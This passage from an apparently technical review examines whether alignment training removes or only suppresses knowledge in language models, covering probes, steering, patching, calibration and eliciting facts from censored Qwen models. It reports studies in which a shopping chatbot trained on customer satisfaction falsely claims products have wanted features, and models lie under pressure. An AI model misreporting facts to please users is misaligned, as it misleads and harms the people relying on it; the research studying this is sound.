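| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The prompt "The Heritage Foundation promotes" had the highest base score. The base model completed it in the Foundation's own voice, while the Instruct model called the Foundation a conservative think tank and listed its positions. This one prompt lies almost five standard deviations above the base model's mean, so the range exaggerates how much the spread of scores narrowed. The standard deviation, which fell by a factor of 3.4, is a fairer measure.

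The scores are hard to interpret politically. The probe's direction comes from the Instruct model, and Tam warns that it may not measure partisanship in the base model. Even in the Instruct model, it picks up more than partisanship. The answers were balanced, but their average score (0.169) was more Republican than that of Republican tweets (0.080). Tam attributes 68% of this average to a constant inherited from the collection of tweets, and most of the rest to a formal style with numbered points, which was more common in Republican tweets.

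For the causal test, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Tam chose two patterns with political content and three that reflected style. On 12 prompts, Tam added each pattern to the layer-18 hidden states at several strengths. Adding the pattern for attacks on President Biden made the base model continue "DEI programs in the federal government are" with "a joke", while the Instruct model still gave a neutral description. Tam concluded that alignment training had stopped partisan content in the hidden states from influencing the text but had not removed that content.

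The contrast in this example is clear, but other examples are less convincing. When steered with the pattern for progressive advocacy, the base model called abortion access "a right, not a privilege", though it had also said this without steering. Tam also notes that steering shifted the probe score equally in both models. This isn't evidence that the two models represent politics alike, because the score is a weighted sum of the hidden state, and adding the same vector changes that sum by the same amount whatever the hidden state was before.

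"Severing" is also too strong a word for what happened to the path. Tam cites earlier work in which pushing the Instruct model's hidden states along the probe's whole direction reversed its stance on some issues and made it invent political authorities. That direction could therefore still affect the text, even though the two political patterns had little effect at the strengths tested.

The study covers only one model, and Tam cautions that other training methods may work differently. Llama 3.1's training combined supervised fine-tuning with several rounds of DPO, so the comparison can't show which of them caused the change.

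### Whether narrowing loses information

A signal can be narrowed without losing information. Multiplying every base score by 0.3 and adding 0.14 would give almost exactly the Instruct model's mean and standard deviation, and anyone who knew the multiplier and the offset could recover the base scores. The shift in the bluffing models' probe scores can be undone in the same way.

A reader with limited precision would still lose information. If scores are rounded to the nearest 0.1, they can take 19 different values across the base model's range but only 5 across the Instruct model's. Random errors also matter. If two prompts have base scores one standard deviation apart, and each reading has an error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the reader would order them correctly more than 99.9% of the time before the narrowing and 84% of the time afterwards. Accuracy falls only if the errors arise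 after the narrowing, because earlier errors would shrink along with the signal.

The model's later layers can use only some of the information in its hidden states. If they respond only to large partisan scores, narrowing the range of scores will keep the partisan signal out of the text, even though a probe can still detect it.

Real fine-tuning did more than rescale the scores. Across the 84 prompts, the base model's hidden states activated 706 different patterns from Tam's dictionary, while the Instruct model's activated only 244. On a typical prompt, 18 of the 64 active patterns were the same in both models. Rescaling alone can't explain such a large change, so it may not be reversible. Using the Instruct model's hidden states, the probe can still distinguish Republican from Democratic tweets, with an AUROC of 0.935. Testing whether fine-tuning made them harder to distinguish would require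 a probe fitted to the base model, which *The Neutral Mask* does not include.

### Swapping and silencing layers

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, looked for the layers where fine-tuning has its effect. The experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, its Instruct version, and 80 pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. Chaudhury replaced the base model's hidden states with the Instruct model's, one layer at a time, and measured how much more probable the preferred answer became relative to the rejected one. The controls used randomized hidden states and a model's own hidden states. The middle layers had the largest effect. Replacing only four main directions of variation had about the same effect as replacing the full hidden states.

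Chaudhury's inference that alignment is located in the middle layers doesn't follow. A hidden state at layer 8 contains the effects of all the earlier layers, so patching it can't show where the weights changed. The small effect of patching the late layers is also puzzling. If a patch replaces the last layer's hidden states at every position, the base model should answer almost exactly as the Instruct model does. A much larger effect from patching the middle layers would then exceed the real difference between the two models.

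Other details also call for caution. Chaudhury describes the Instruct model as the product of supervised fine-tuning but labels it "DPO" in the results. The paper also gives two figures for the share of variance held by the four directions, about 15% in one place and 98.6% in another. The experiment is weak evidence about location, but it suggests that the base model's later layers can use the Instruct model's hidden states.

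*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, September 2026) is closer to the question of suppressed facts. In one test, the model reads a text that conflicts with what it learned in pre-training, and the preferred answer is the one in the text. The researchers silenced each of Llama-3-8B's 32 attention layers, which move information between word positions, one at a time and measured the change in the odds of the preferred answer against the alternative. In 283 of 300 questions, at least one layer was multiplying these odds by more than 1.6 while another was dividing them by more than 1.6.

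After DPO, eight layers on average switched which answer they favoured, but eleven still favoured the alternative to the preferred answer, eight of them by a statistically clear margin. These layers may be recalling the answer from pre-training, which would mean that the old fact is still active as well as present. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test what the layers contribute, and a layer could favour the alternative for some other reason.

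Zhang and colleagues also changed models' behaviour without changing their weights. They trained small add-ons, with 256 to 16,384 adjustable numbers, to alter the hidden states at a few places. On a summarization task, a judge preferred summaries by GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model, to human ones 44% of the time at first, and 62% of the time with either the add-ons or DPO. On the conflicting texts, the add-ons raised Llama-3-8B's rate of preferred answers from 59% to 83%, while DPO raised it to 89%. In another setting, the add-ons raised the rate to 82%, but none of the answers matched the expected wording exactly.

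A model's output can therefore change a lot without any information being lost from its weights. This doesn't show that DPO loses nothing, because DPO changes the weights.

### Effects that the model would never produce

An intervention can put a network into a state that no prompt would cause, and the result may reveal little about how the network normally works. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) illustrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a tiny network of three units. The first copies the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always 0, and the third carries the input to the output.

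Suppose a hidden state has three units, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. An input of 1 gives the hidden state (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while an input of −1 gives (−1, 0, −1) and an output of −1. Patching the first run with the second, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally, spreads the first unit's change over both. The hidden state becomes (0, −1, 1) and the output becomes −1. The direction seems to control the output, but the patch works only by changing the second unit, which is always 0 in normal use.

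Copying the first two units in full would give (−1, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1, which exposes the problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) uses this kind of comparison as a control. In a real model that Makelov and colleagues studied, patching one misleading direction reduced the measured effect by 46.7%, while the figure for patching the whole component was −8%. But the direction they considered genuine also had a larger effect than the whole component, so the comparison can give reason to suspect a direction but can't establish that it is misleading.

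Another control checks whether the altered hidden state looks normal. Grant and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often push hidden states outside their usual range. This is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a hidden pathway. The software toolkit *reward-lens* (2026) flags any patched state that is too far from the normal ones.

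Distance doesn't reliably show which interventions work through hidden pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models, so they knew which successful interventions depended on them. The toolkit's distance measure identified these interventions with an AUROC from 0.28 to 0.82, depending on the model and task. Liu and Chen had more success when they forced each neuron in the later layers back into the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. The AUROC of this test was at least 0.82 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their range. It fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

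In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions failed this test. That is reassuring, although the test almost never detects abnormal combinations. The risk is greater when a program searches for the most effective direction. On one task, 81% to 100% of the successes found this way relied mainly on planted pathways that drove neurons out of range.

These checks concern patches within a single model. A hidden state copied from an Instruct model may be unusual for a base model even if the patch replaces all of it, so Liu and Chen's reassuring figure doesn't apply to Chaudhury's experiment. Zhang and colleagues used optimization to find their add-ons, so the add-ons' success is weak evidence about how the model normally forms its answers.

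The objection matters less if the question is whether information survives fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues put GPT-2 into an artificial state when they made seven neurons more sensitive, but the vectors that produced the toxic words were already in its weights. An intervention is good evidence that information survived if it doesn't add that information itself. Shi and colleagues' weight resets do add it, and copying a hidden state from the base model could too.

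An intervention that changes nothing is harder to interpret. When researchers disable a layer, other components can compensate for it, and a push that is strong enough for one model may be too weak for another. The Instruct model's neutral answers in Tam's test could mean that it no longer uses the two political patterns, or that it needs a stronger push.

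## Asking the model in other ways

Researchers can look for surviving knowledge without using a model's hidden states by asking for the same fact in a different way, which they call elicitation. Suppose a model denies a fact in conversation but gives it correctly in a quiz, and the quiz question didn't reveal it. Both answers come from the same weights, so the weights must have held the fact all along, and only the answer in conversation was garbled.

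However, a correct answer to the quiz question doesn't show that the fact was present in the hidden states while the model was writing the false answer, because the quiz question produces its own hidden states. This difference matters for monitoring hidden states during conversations, but not for finding out whether the model retains dangerous knowledge.

### What the shop chatbot claimed

The shop chatbot in *Machine Bullshit* gave both kinds of report. Liang and colleagues wrote three versions of each of 1,200 shopping conversations. The versions differed in whether the private listing showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it lacked the feature, or left the feature unspecified. A second language model read the chatbot's answer and recorded what the chatbot claimed. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8b in percent.

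| Listing | Before: "has it" | Before: unclear | Before: "lacks it" | After: "has it" | After: unclear | After: "lacks it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has it | 87.5 | 8.8 | 3.7 | 97.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Unspecified | 20.9 | 62.3 | 16.8 | 84.5 | 9.7 | 5.8 |
| Lacks it | 11.8 | 26.3 | 61.9 | 67.9 | 6.3 | 25.8 |

The "before" model could already chat like an assistant, so the comparison isolates one later round of preference fine-tuning. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes that round, in which a larger Llama model played the customers. The training rewarded the chatbot for how satisfied the customers were at the end of the conversation, before they found out what they had bought.

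Liang and colleagues summarized each half of the table with Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two sets of categories are associated. If the claims had nothing to do with the listing, all three rows would be the same. For each cell, one takes the difference between the actual count and the count expected in that case, squares it, and divides by the expected count. The sum over all cells is called χ², and

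V = √(χ² / (n(k − 1))),

where n is the number of answers and k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller (here both are 3). V is 0 if the claims are unrelated to the listing and 1 if each listing always leads to its own distinct claim. It fell from 0.575 to 0.269, a drop of 0.306 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.278 to 0.334. The published percentages for Llama-2-7b give a similar fall, from about 0.43 to 0.21.

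For a customer, the training mostly made the positive claims less reliable. If the three kinds of listing are equally common, as they were in this test, a claim that the product had the feature was right 73% of the time before the training and 39% afterwards, compared with 33% for a blind guess. A claim that it lacked the feature stayed about as reliable, at 75% before and 79% afterwards. The flattering report in the section on Blackwell's theorem had the same pattern.

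The new claims are also very nearly a garbling of the old ones. A program given only the old chatbot's claims could match the new chatbot's percentages to within about one point in every cell. It would leave every "has it" alone and change 87% of the "unclear" claims to "has it". Of the "lacks it" claims, it would change 55% to "has it" and 5% to "unclear".

Customers who knew about this habit could protect themselves by ignoring the signal, but real customers did not know about it. *RLHS* reports a study with 200 people in which buying an unsuitable product scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a suitable one scored up to 1, depending on the price. People advised by a chatbot trained on immediate satisfaction averaged −0.16, so they would have done better to buy nothing. In Blackwell's theory a signal can't have a negative value, because the theory assumes that the decision maker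 knows how the signal works.

### Uncommitted or confused

Liang and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had become more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it. The near-garbling fits this reading, since it would arise if the chatbot still read the listing as it used to and then exaggerated. But the near-garbling is a relation between two tables of probabilities, and a chatbot that had started to misread its listings could produce the same relation. Cramér's V has the same limitation, because it compares the listing with the claim and doesn't measure what the model believed in between.

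Liang and colleagues measured that belief as the probability of a "yes" to the direct question described at the start. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between this probability and the claim. It rose by 0.285 after the training (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355).

A rise in the index doesn't show whether training scrambled the beliefs or changed only the claims, either. If training had scrambled the beliefs, their correlation with the claims would probably have fallen too. But the index can also rise when the claims still depend entirely on the beliefs. Suppose the beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the chatbot claims a feature whenever its belief is above 0.5. The index is then 0.13. If the chatbot lowers its threshold to 0.1, the index rises to 0.48.

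A better test would check the model's beliefs against the listing before and after training, in cases where the listing gives an answer. It would use AUROC, so that a general drift towards "yes" doesn't count as lost knowledge. *Machine Bullshit* doesn't report this comparison.

*RLHS* provides some indirect evidence from standard truthfulness tests unrelated to shopping. Llama-3-8b's accuracy on one set of multiple-choice questions hardly changed, from 0.49 to 0.50. When the model had to judge whether a text contained made-up information, its accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.50 for answers to questions and from 0.58 to 0.51 for summaries, which is about what guessing would achieve. The model may have become genuinely confused, or it may have become more inclined to approve of everything it read, which would be a shifted cutoff like that of the frozen probes in the bluffing models. Its accuracy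 on this test also had little room to fall, since it was barely better than guessing to begin with.

"Uncommitted" is therefore the more plausible description of what happened to the shop claims, but the published results don't rule out some confusion as well.

### Multiple-choice answers as a measure of belief

A multiple-choice answer is a trained behaviour like any other. Training that rewards a chatbot for telling customers "yes" may also raise the probability of "yes" in a quiz. Some of the possible distortions are mechanical and easy to check:

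- The most probable first word may not be one of the options, or it may match an option's label by accident, as when "A" begins an ordinary sentence. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes both errors. Researchers can check how much of the probability goes to the permitted answers, or write the opening words of the answer themselves.
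- The model may favour whichever option comes first. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) reports abandoning one way of asking a Gemini model for its beliefs because the answers depended on the order of the options. In the shop test "yes" was always option 1, so the control would be to swap the two.
- The model may pick the least implausible option without knowing the answer. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) reviews evidence for this and notes that multiple-choice and long-form questions often test different behaviour. Asking the question in an open form as well helps to detect it.

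A more demanding control is to count an answer as the model's belief only if the model gives it consistently when asked several times. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask three times in neutral terms and, for yes/no matters, add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record "no belief". They then compare the belief with the model's reply to a prompt that pressures it to say something false, for example in a press statement. None of the leading models whose results they show was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. The weights were the same for both kinds of prompt, so a prompt alone can garble what a model says.

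Consistent answers do seem to reflect something that matters inside the model. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained a model to admit when its previous answer was false, using hard questions that it always got wrong, usually in the same way. Most of the gain in honesty on other tasks disappeared when the admissions were based on the real facts, which contradicted the model's usual answers. Much of it came back when they were based on the usual answers instead.

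Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, could account for a model's answers. They asked a range of models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three subjects: kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. The questions asked for probabilities, decisions and bets. For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some of the answers ranked the others correctly 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models scored much lower, which is a reason for caution about the shop test, because it used small models from 2023 and 2024.

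A model's decisions can also reveal knowledge that its stated beliefs leave out. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability contained everything the model knew about the disease, the decision wouldn't help predict the true diagnosis once that probability was known. It did help, so the models knew more than they stated, although the difference was small for the strongest models. Running this test before and after safety fine-tuning would show whether the training had widened the gap between what a model states and what its decisions reveal. A gap of zero would be weaker evidence, because a model that both answers and decides at random would also show no gap.

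These controls all fail if training has changed the model's answers in every format. A model that denied a fact in conversation, in quizzes and in its decisions would count as sincerely believing the denial. A probe can provide a check that doesn't rely on the model's answers. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) uses one to measure the extent to which a model trained to assert a false claim still ranks the true version above it.

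### Models that their developers censored

Casademunt and colleagues' study of Chinese models is the most detailed test of methods for eliciting facts stored in a model's weights. They started with 960 questions on 12 subjects that China censors and kept those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used ten to tune the methods and 90 for the test. GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, answered each test question 20 times. The researchers then listed the facts that it gave at least three times and that a third model judged correct, more than 1,500 in all.

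Many earlier elicitation studies planted a secret in a model and trained the model to hide it. Researchers then know exactly what the model is hiding, but the secret is artificial. A short, narrow round of training can leave traces that make the secret easy to find for reasons that wouldn't apply elsewhere. A censored fact is more like the facts that safety training suppresses. The model presumably learned it from ordinary text during pre-training, and a developer then trained the model not to state it. This difference affects how well elicitation methods work. One method, having the model continue the user's side of the conversation, had worked well on planted secrets but recovered fewer facts from the censored Qwen models than ordinary questions did.

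This case only partly resembles safety training, because safety training mostly teaches refusal, while Qwen3 tended to answer these questions falsely. Casademunt and colleagues expect that simply disabling refusal would work best for questions the model always refuses.

They compared several kinds of methods on Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Some changed only the prompt, by asking for honesty, supplying the start of an answer, presenting the question as part of a document for the model to continue, or showing the model earlier truthful exchanges on other subjects. Others changed the hidden states or the weights, by removing the refusal direction, steering towards truthfulness, or fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to China. Each method produced ten answers per question. In the table, a fact counts as recovered if more of the ten answers stated it than contradicted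 it. All figures are percentages of the listed facts.

| Method | 32B: recovered | 32B: contradicted | 8B: recovered | 8B: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 68.8 | 22.2 | 26.5 | 43.8 |
| Request for honesty | 76.1 | 19.6 | 26.9 | 42.0 |
| Start of answer supplied | 77.4 | 14.7 | 36.7 | 36.2 |
| Document to continue | 85.1 | 7.5 | 60.9 | 22.1 |
| Truthful exchanges shown | 85.9 | 8.3 | 49.7 | 37.9 |
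| Refusal direction removed | 85.7 | 9.0 | 42.5 | 38.0 |
| Steering | 84.9 | 9.9 | 39.5 | 37.0 |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 77.3 | 16.6 | 73.2 | 20.2 |

Repetition alone accounts for some of the recovery. A single ordinary answer from the 32B model contained 45% of the facts on average, while ten answers together contained 69%. The best methods raised this to 86%, and raised the 8B model's figure from 26% to 73%. The methods also worked on much larger models. Showing DeepSeek-R1 truthful exchanges raised its figure from 26% to 92%, and the document method raised Qwen3.5-397B's from 40% to 81%.

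Showing the model random conversations, with no special emphasis on truth, also helped considerably, so the methods don't all work by making the model more honest. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that a long context weakens the effect of the censorship training. This doesn't affect whether the facts survived, but it suggests that the training only weakly suppressed them.

The censored models could also recognise their own false answers. When Casademunt and colleagues presented an answer as another model's work and asked whether it was accurate, the 32B model reached a balanced accuracy of 86%, and the 8B model 83%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on true and false answers, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-4.1 mini scored 92% and 96% on the same answers. The Qwen models may have recognised the official phrasing of a censored answer rather than its falsehood. Researchers could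 test this with false claims in neutral language and true ones in official language.

Asking the models directly whether their last answer had been inaccurate worked less well. The 32B model scored 75% and the 8B model only 34%, because the 8B model answered yes more often after true answers than after false ones. As with swapped labels, someone who knew this could reverse each of the 8B model's replies and be right about 66% of the time.

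### Questions that supply the answer

If a researcher asks "Isn't it true that soldiers fired on the crowd?" and the model agrees, the fact may have come from the question. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), models trained to adopt false statements from the prompt used them in their reasoning as if they were their own knowledge, invented supporting details and dismissed the true account as outdated. Ordinary models haven't had this training, but the example shows that a fluent, detailed answer doesn't prove that the model already knew the fact.

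The simplest control is to leave out the fact being tested. Ren and colleagues avoid prompts that mention "new evidence", because these could change the belief being measured. When Casademunt and colleagues supplied the start of an answer, they only rephrased the question as a statement. Their fine-tuning data didn't cover the censored subjects, and the version of the data they used for the final test came from Qwen3 itself, so it couldn't have introduced facts from a Western model.

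The document prompt describes a censored Chinese system and then asks for an unbiased system's answer, which hints that the truth is unflattering to the Chinese government. A model could produce some correct criticisms by following that hint. Asking about invented events of the same kind would test for this. If the method also produced confident accounts of massacres that never happened, its successes with real events would be much weaker evidence. Specific details, such as the year the founder of Falun Gong left China, are better evidence because a general hint doesn't reveal them.

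### When a method finds nothing

On the 8B model, continuing the user's side of the conversation recovered 18% of the facts, while fine-tuning the model on honesty recovered 73%. A researcher who had tried only the first method might have concluded that the remaining facts were gone. But on the 32B model, honesty fine-tuning was one of the weaker methods. Failure to recover a fact is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost it until the researcher has tried several methods and shown that they work on facts the model is known to hold, preferably facts that the same kind of training has suppressed.

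The best single method failed to recover 14% of the facts from the 32B model and 27% from the 8B model, so the censorship training could have erased at most these shares of the listed facts. Different methods may have missed different facts, so combining them could recover more. The 8B model may also never have learned some of the facts, because it is small or because its developer filtered the pre-training text. Telling those facts from erased ones would require asking the same questions of each model as it was before the censorship training, but Casademunt and colleagues compared the Qwen models only with GPT-4.1 mini.

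## Lost calibration and lost information

A model's confidence in its answer may be the probability it assigns to the answer's words, the probability it assigns to "yes" when someone asks whether the answer is right, or a percentage it writes out. After fine-tuning, these figures are often too high, which makes them misleading, but they don't necessarily carry less information.

Suppose a base model gives half of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and 90% of those are right. It gives the other half 0.6, and 60% of those are right. If fine-tuning leaves the answers alone but changes 0.9 to 0.99 and 0.6 to 0.8, a reader who has checked enough answers can translate the new figures back into the old ones. If it changes both to 0.95, the reader can still find out that 75% of all the answers are right, but can't tell the more reliable half from the rest.

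The difference matters to someone who gains 1 by acting on a right answer and loses 3 by acting on a wrong one. They should act only on the answers that are 90% likely to be right, which earns them an average of 0.3 per answer, counting the ones they skip. If the model reports 0.99 and 0.8, they can still do this by converting those figures to the true probabilities. If they take the figures at face value, they will act on every answer and earn nothing on average. If every figure is 0.95, they can't tell which answers are 90% likely to be right, even if they know how to convert the figures.

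### Calibration error and AUROC

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. AUROC here measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower Brier scores are better.

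| Confidences for the two halves | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Value to a reader who can translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.165 | 0.3 |
| 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.145 | 0.70 | 0.189 | 0.3 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.228 | 0 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0 |

The last row has perfect calibration but no information about which answers are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that a model can push ECE towards zero this way, by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. AUROC has the opposite weakness because it depends only on the order of the confidence scores. No strictly increasing rescaling can change AUROC, however badly it distorts the scores, so a fall in AUROC must have another cause.

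### Ranking weather forecasters

DeGroot and Fienberg connected calibration with Blackwell's order in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (1983). They imagined two weather forecasters who each state a probability of rain every day. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when they forecast 30%, and likewise for every other probability. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if some garbling of A's forecasts produces calibrated forecasts with the same distribution as B's.

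For well-calibrated forecasters, this ranking is the same as Blackwell's. The forecaster who states the long-run frequency of rain every day ranks lowest, and the one who always says 0% or 100% and is always right ranks highest. To compare two forecasters, A and B, one calculates the average amount by which each one's figures fall below a cut-off, counting figures above it as zero. A ranks at least as high as B if A's average is never smaller than B's for any cut-off between 0 and 1. This requires only a tally of how often each forecaster gives each figure, which is far less than a full test of hidden states would need.

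DeGroot and Fienberg also showed that the Brier score, like every score that rewards honest forecasts, splits into one part for calibration and another for refinement. For confidences of 0.99 and 0.8, the Brier score of 0.189 consists of 0.024 for poor calibration and 0.165 for limited refinement. A reader who replaces each stated confidence with the observed frequency removes the calibration part and leaves the refinement part unchanged. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) treat refinement as the sign of expertise because a forecaster can always make the calibration part as small as they like.

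This is harder to apply to fine-tuning because DeGroot and Fienberg's forecasters predict the same rain, while a base model and its fine-tuned version often give different answers, so their confidences are about different events. If fine-tuning corrects a model's obvious mistakes, the remaining ones will be harder to spot, and AUROC can fall even though the model has lost no information. Asking both models to judge the same list of answers would avoid this problem.

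### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling is the most common repair for overconfidence. It raises the probability of each option to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities. At T = 2.5, for example, 0.99 and 0.01 become 0.86 and 0.14. As Mattei and Loureiro (2026) explain in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, researchers usually choose the T that gives the right answers the highest probability on a set of labelled questions, and the repair never changes which option is most probable.

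Temperature scaling keeps questions in the same order of confidence when each has two options, but it can change the order when there are more. Suppose a model gives the four options of one question probabilities of 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, and those of another 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. It is more confident about the second question, but at T = 2.5 the top probability becomes 0.54 for the first and 0.42 for the second, which reverses the order. This can change the AUROC of the top probability, even though no information is lost, because anyone who sees all four probabilities can undo the scaling.

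Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, and replaces a confidence c with 1/(1 + e^−(ac+b)). If a is positive, the new confidence strictly increases with c.

### Two early results

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. After RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness, the same kind of model looked badly miscalibrated. A single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests.

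This suggests that much of the damage was a rescaling that a reader could undo without knowing the subject of the question. The rescaling would be exact if RLHF had raised every option's probability to the same power. In the ideal case, this happens when an option's reward grows in proportion to its original log-probability. A reward for flattery would shift the odds in other ways. However, the experiment measured calibration, and a model can be well calibrated with hardly any information. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't repair.

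A year later, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B on open questions. RLHF generally worsened both the calibration error of the model's probabilities and a measure called AUC. Like AUROC, AUC depends only on the order of the confidences, so this looks like evidence of garbling.

Tian and colleagues' AUC is the average accuracy of the most confident 1% of answers, the most confident 2%, and so on up to all of them, which makes it a different measure from AUROC. If the model's confidence ranks its answers randomly, AUC equals its overall accuracy. If every right answer ranks above every wrong one, a model that is right half the time scores about 0.85, while one that is always right scores 1. AUC can therefore fall because the model gave more wrong answers, even if its confidence separated them from the right ones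 as well as before.

How confidence was measured may also have mattered. Tian and colleagues estimated the chat model's probabilities by sampling ten answers and taking the share that agreed with the most common one. Suppose fine-tuning sharpens the probabilities of the most common answers to two questions from 0.95 and 0.85 to 0.9994 and 0.987. The exact probabilities still rank the two questions, but sampling will usually give both a confidence of 1, because all ten answers will agree 99% of the time for the first and 88% for the second. Before the sharpening, all ten would have agreed 60% and 20% of the time.

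Temperature scaling can't lower an estimated probability of exactly 1, because 1 raised to any power is 1 and the other options stay at 0. This probably helps explain why it corrected the chat model's calibration less well than that of Anthropic's model. It cut the chat model's calibration error only from 0.151 to 0.124 on the trivia questions, and from 0.405 to 0.361 on questions about common misconceptions. The two studies also used different models, training and question formats, so they don't contradict each other. Kadavath and colleagues' result points to a large rescaling of the probabilities, while Tian and colleagues' result leaves open whether information was also lost.

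Asking the chat model to write down a probability halved its calibration error on trivia, to 0.071, but AUC fell from 0.865 to 0.793. The written probabilities matched how often the model was right more closely on average, but were apparently less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Some of the fall in AUC may again reflect lower accuracy.

### Overconfidence from reinforcement learning

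Later work confirms that fine-tuned models are less well calibrated than base models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports this gap both with and without a chat format, so the format isn't the cause.

GRPO, the algorithm that scores several answers to a prompt against each other, can make models overconfident because it divides the scores in each group of answers by their standard deviation. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of uncertain yes/no outcomes. GRPO made them highly overconfident, while PPO and another algorithm left them well calibrated.

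Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, the model forecasts 0.80, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Raising the forecast to 0.81 raises the reward by 0.012 when the event happens and lowers it by 0.051 when it doesn't. Because the event happens four times as often as it doesn't, the two effects almost cancel, and the forecast stays near 0.80. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the upward and downward corrections about the same size. The 80% of cases that push the forecast up then outweigh the 20% that push it down, and the forecast climbs towards 1.

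If this continued indefinitely, events with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 would both get a forecast of 1, and the forecasts would no longer distinguish them. If it stops earlier, the model may still give the more likely event a higher forecast.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) directly measured AUROC before and after further training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with three methods on the same data, which covered seven question sets. The table gives averages over the seven sets.

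| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |

Xie and colleagues write in their summary that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. But compared with the starting model, GRPO hardly changed AUROC, and both methods lowered calibration error. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower error to higher accuracy. Almost all of DPO's average fall in AUROC comes from one set of maths problems, where AUROC dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. The model solved about 93% of those problems, so the AUROC there depends on relatively few wrong answers. On the other six sets, average AUROC stayed at 0.81.

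The rise after supervised fine-tuning may reflect new learning rather than information the starting model had but didn't express, because the training data included examples of judging whether answers were right. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, and the experiment used none of the three methods for safety. It therefore shows how additional training affects confidence, but can't show what the original fine-tuning had done.

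Sharpened confidences are awkward to use in practice. In one test, software looked up documents whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased the share of questions looked up from 25% to 31%, because most confidences were close to 0 or 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%. Making use of the order of sharpened confidences would require very fine thresholds.

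### Confidence after repeated self-training

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, tried to separate a change in overall confidence from a change in ranking. They studied recursive self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers, rather than safety training. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 trivia questions and then trained on its answers. They tested each version on 600 multiple-choice questions and ran the experiment three times.

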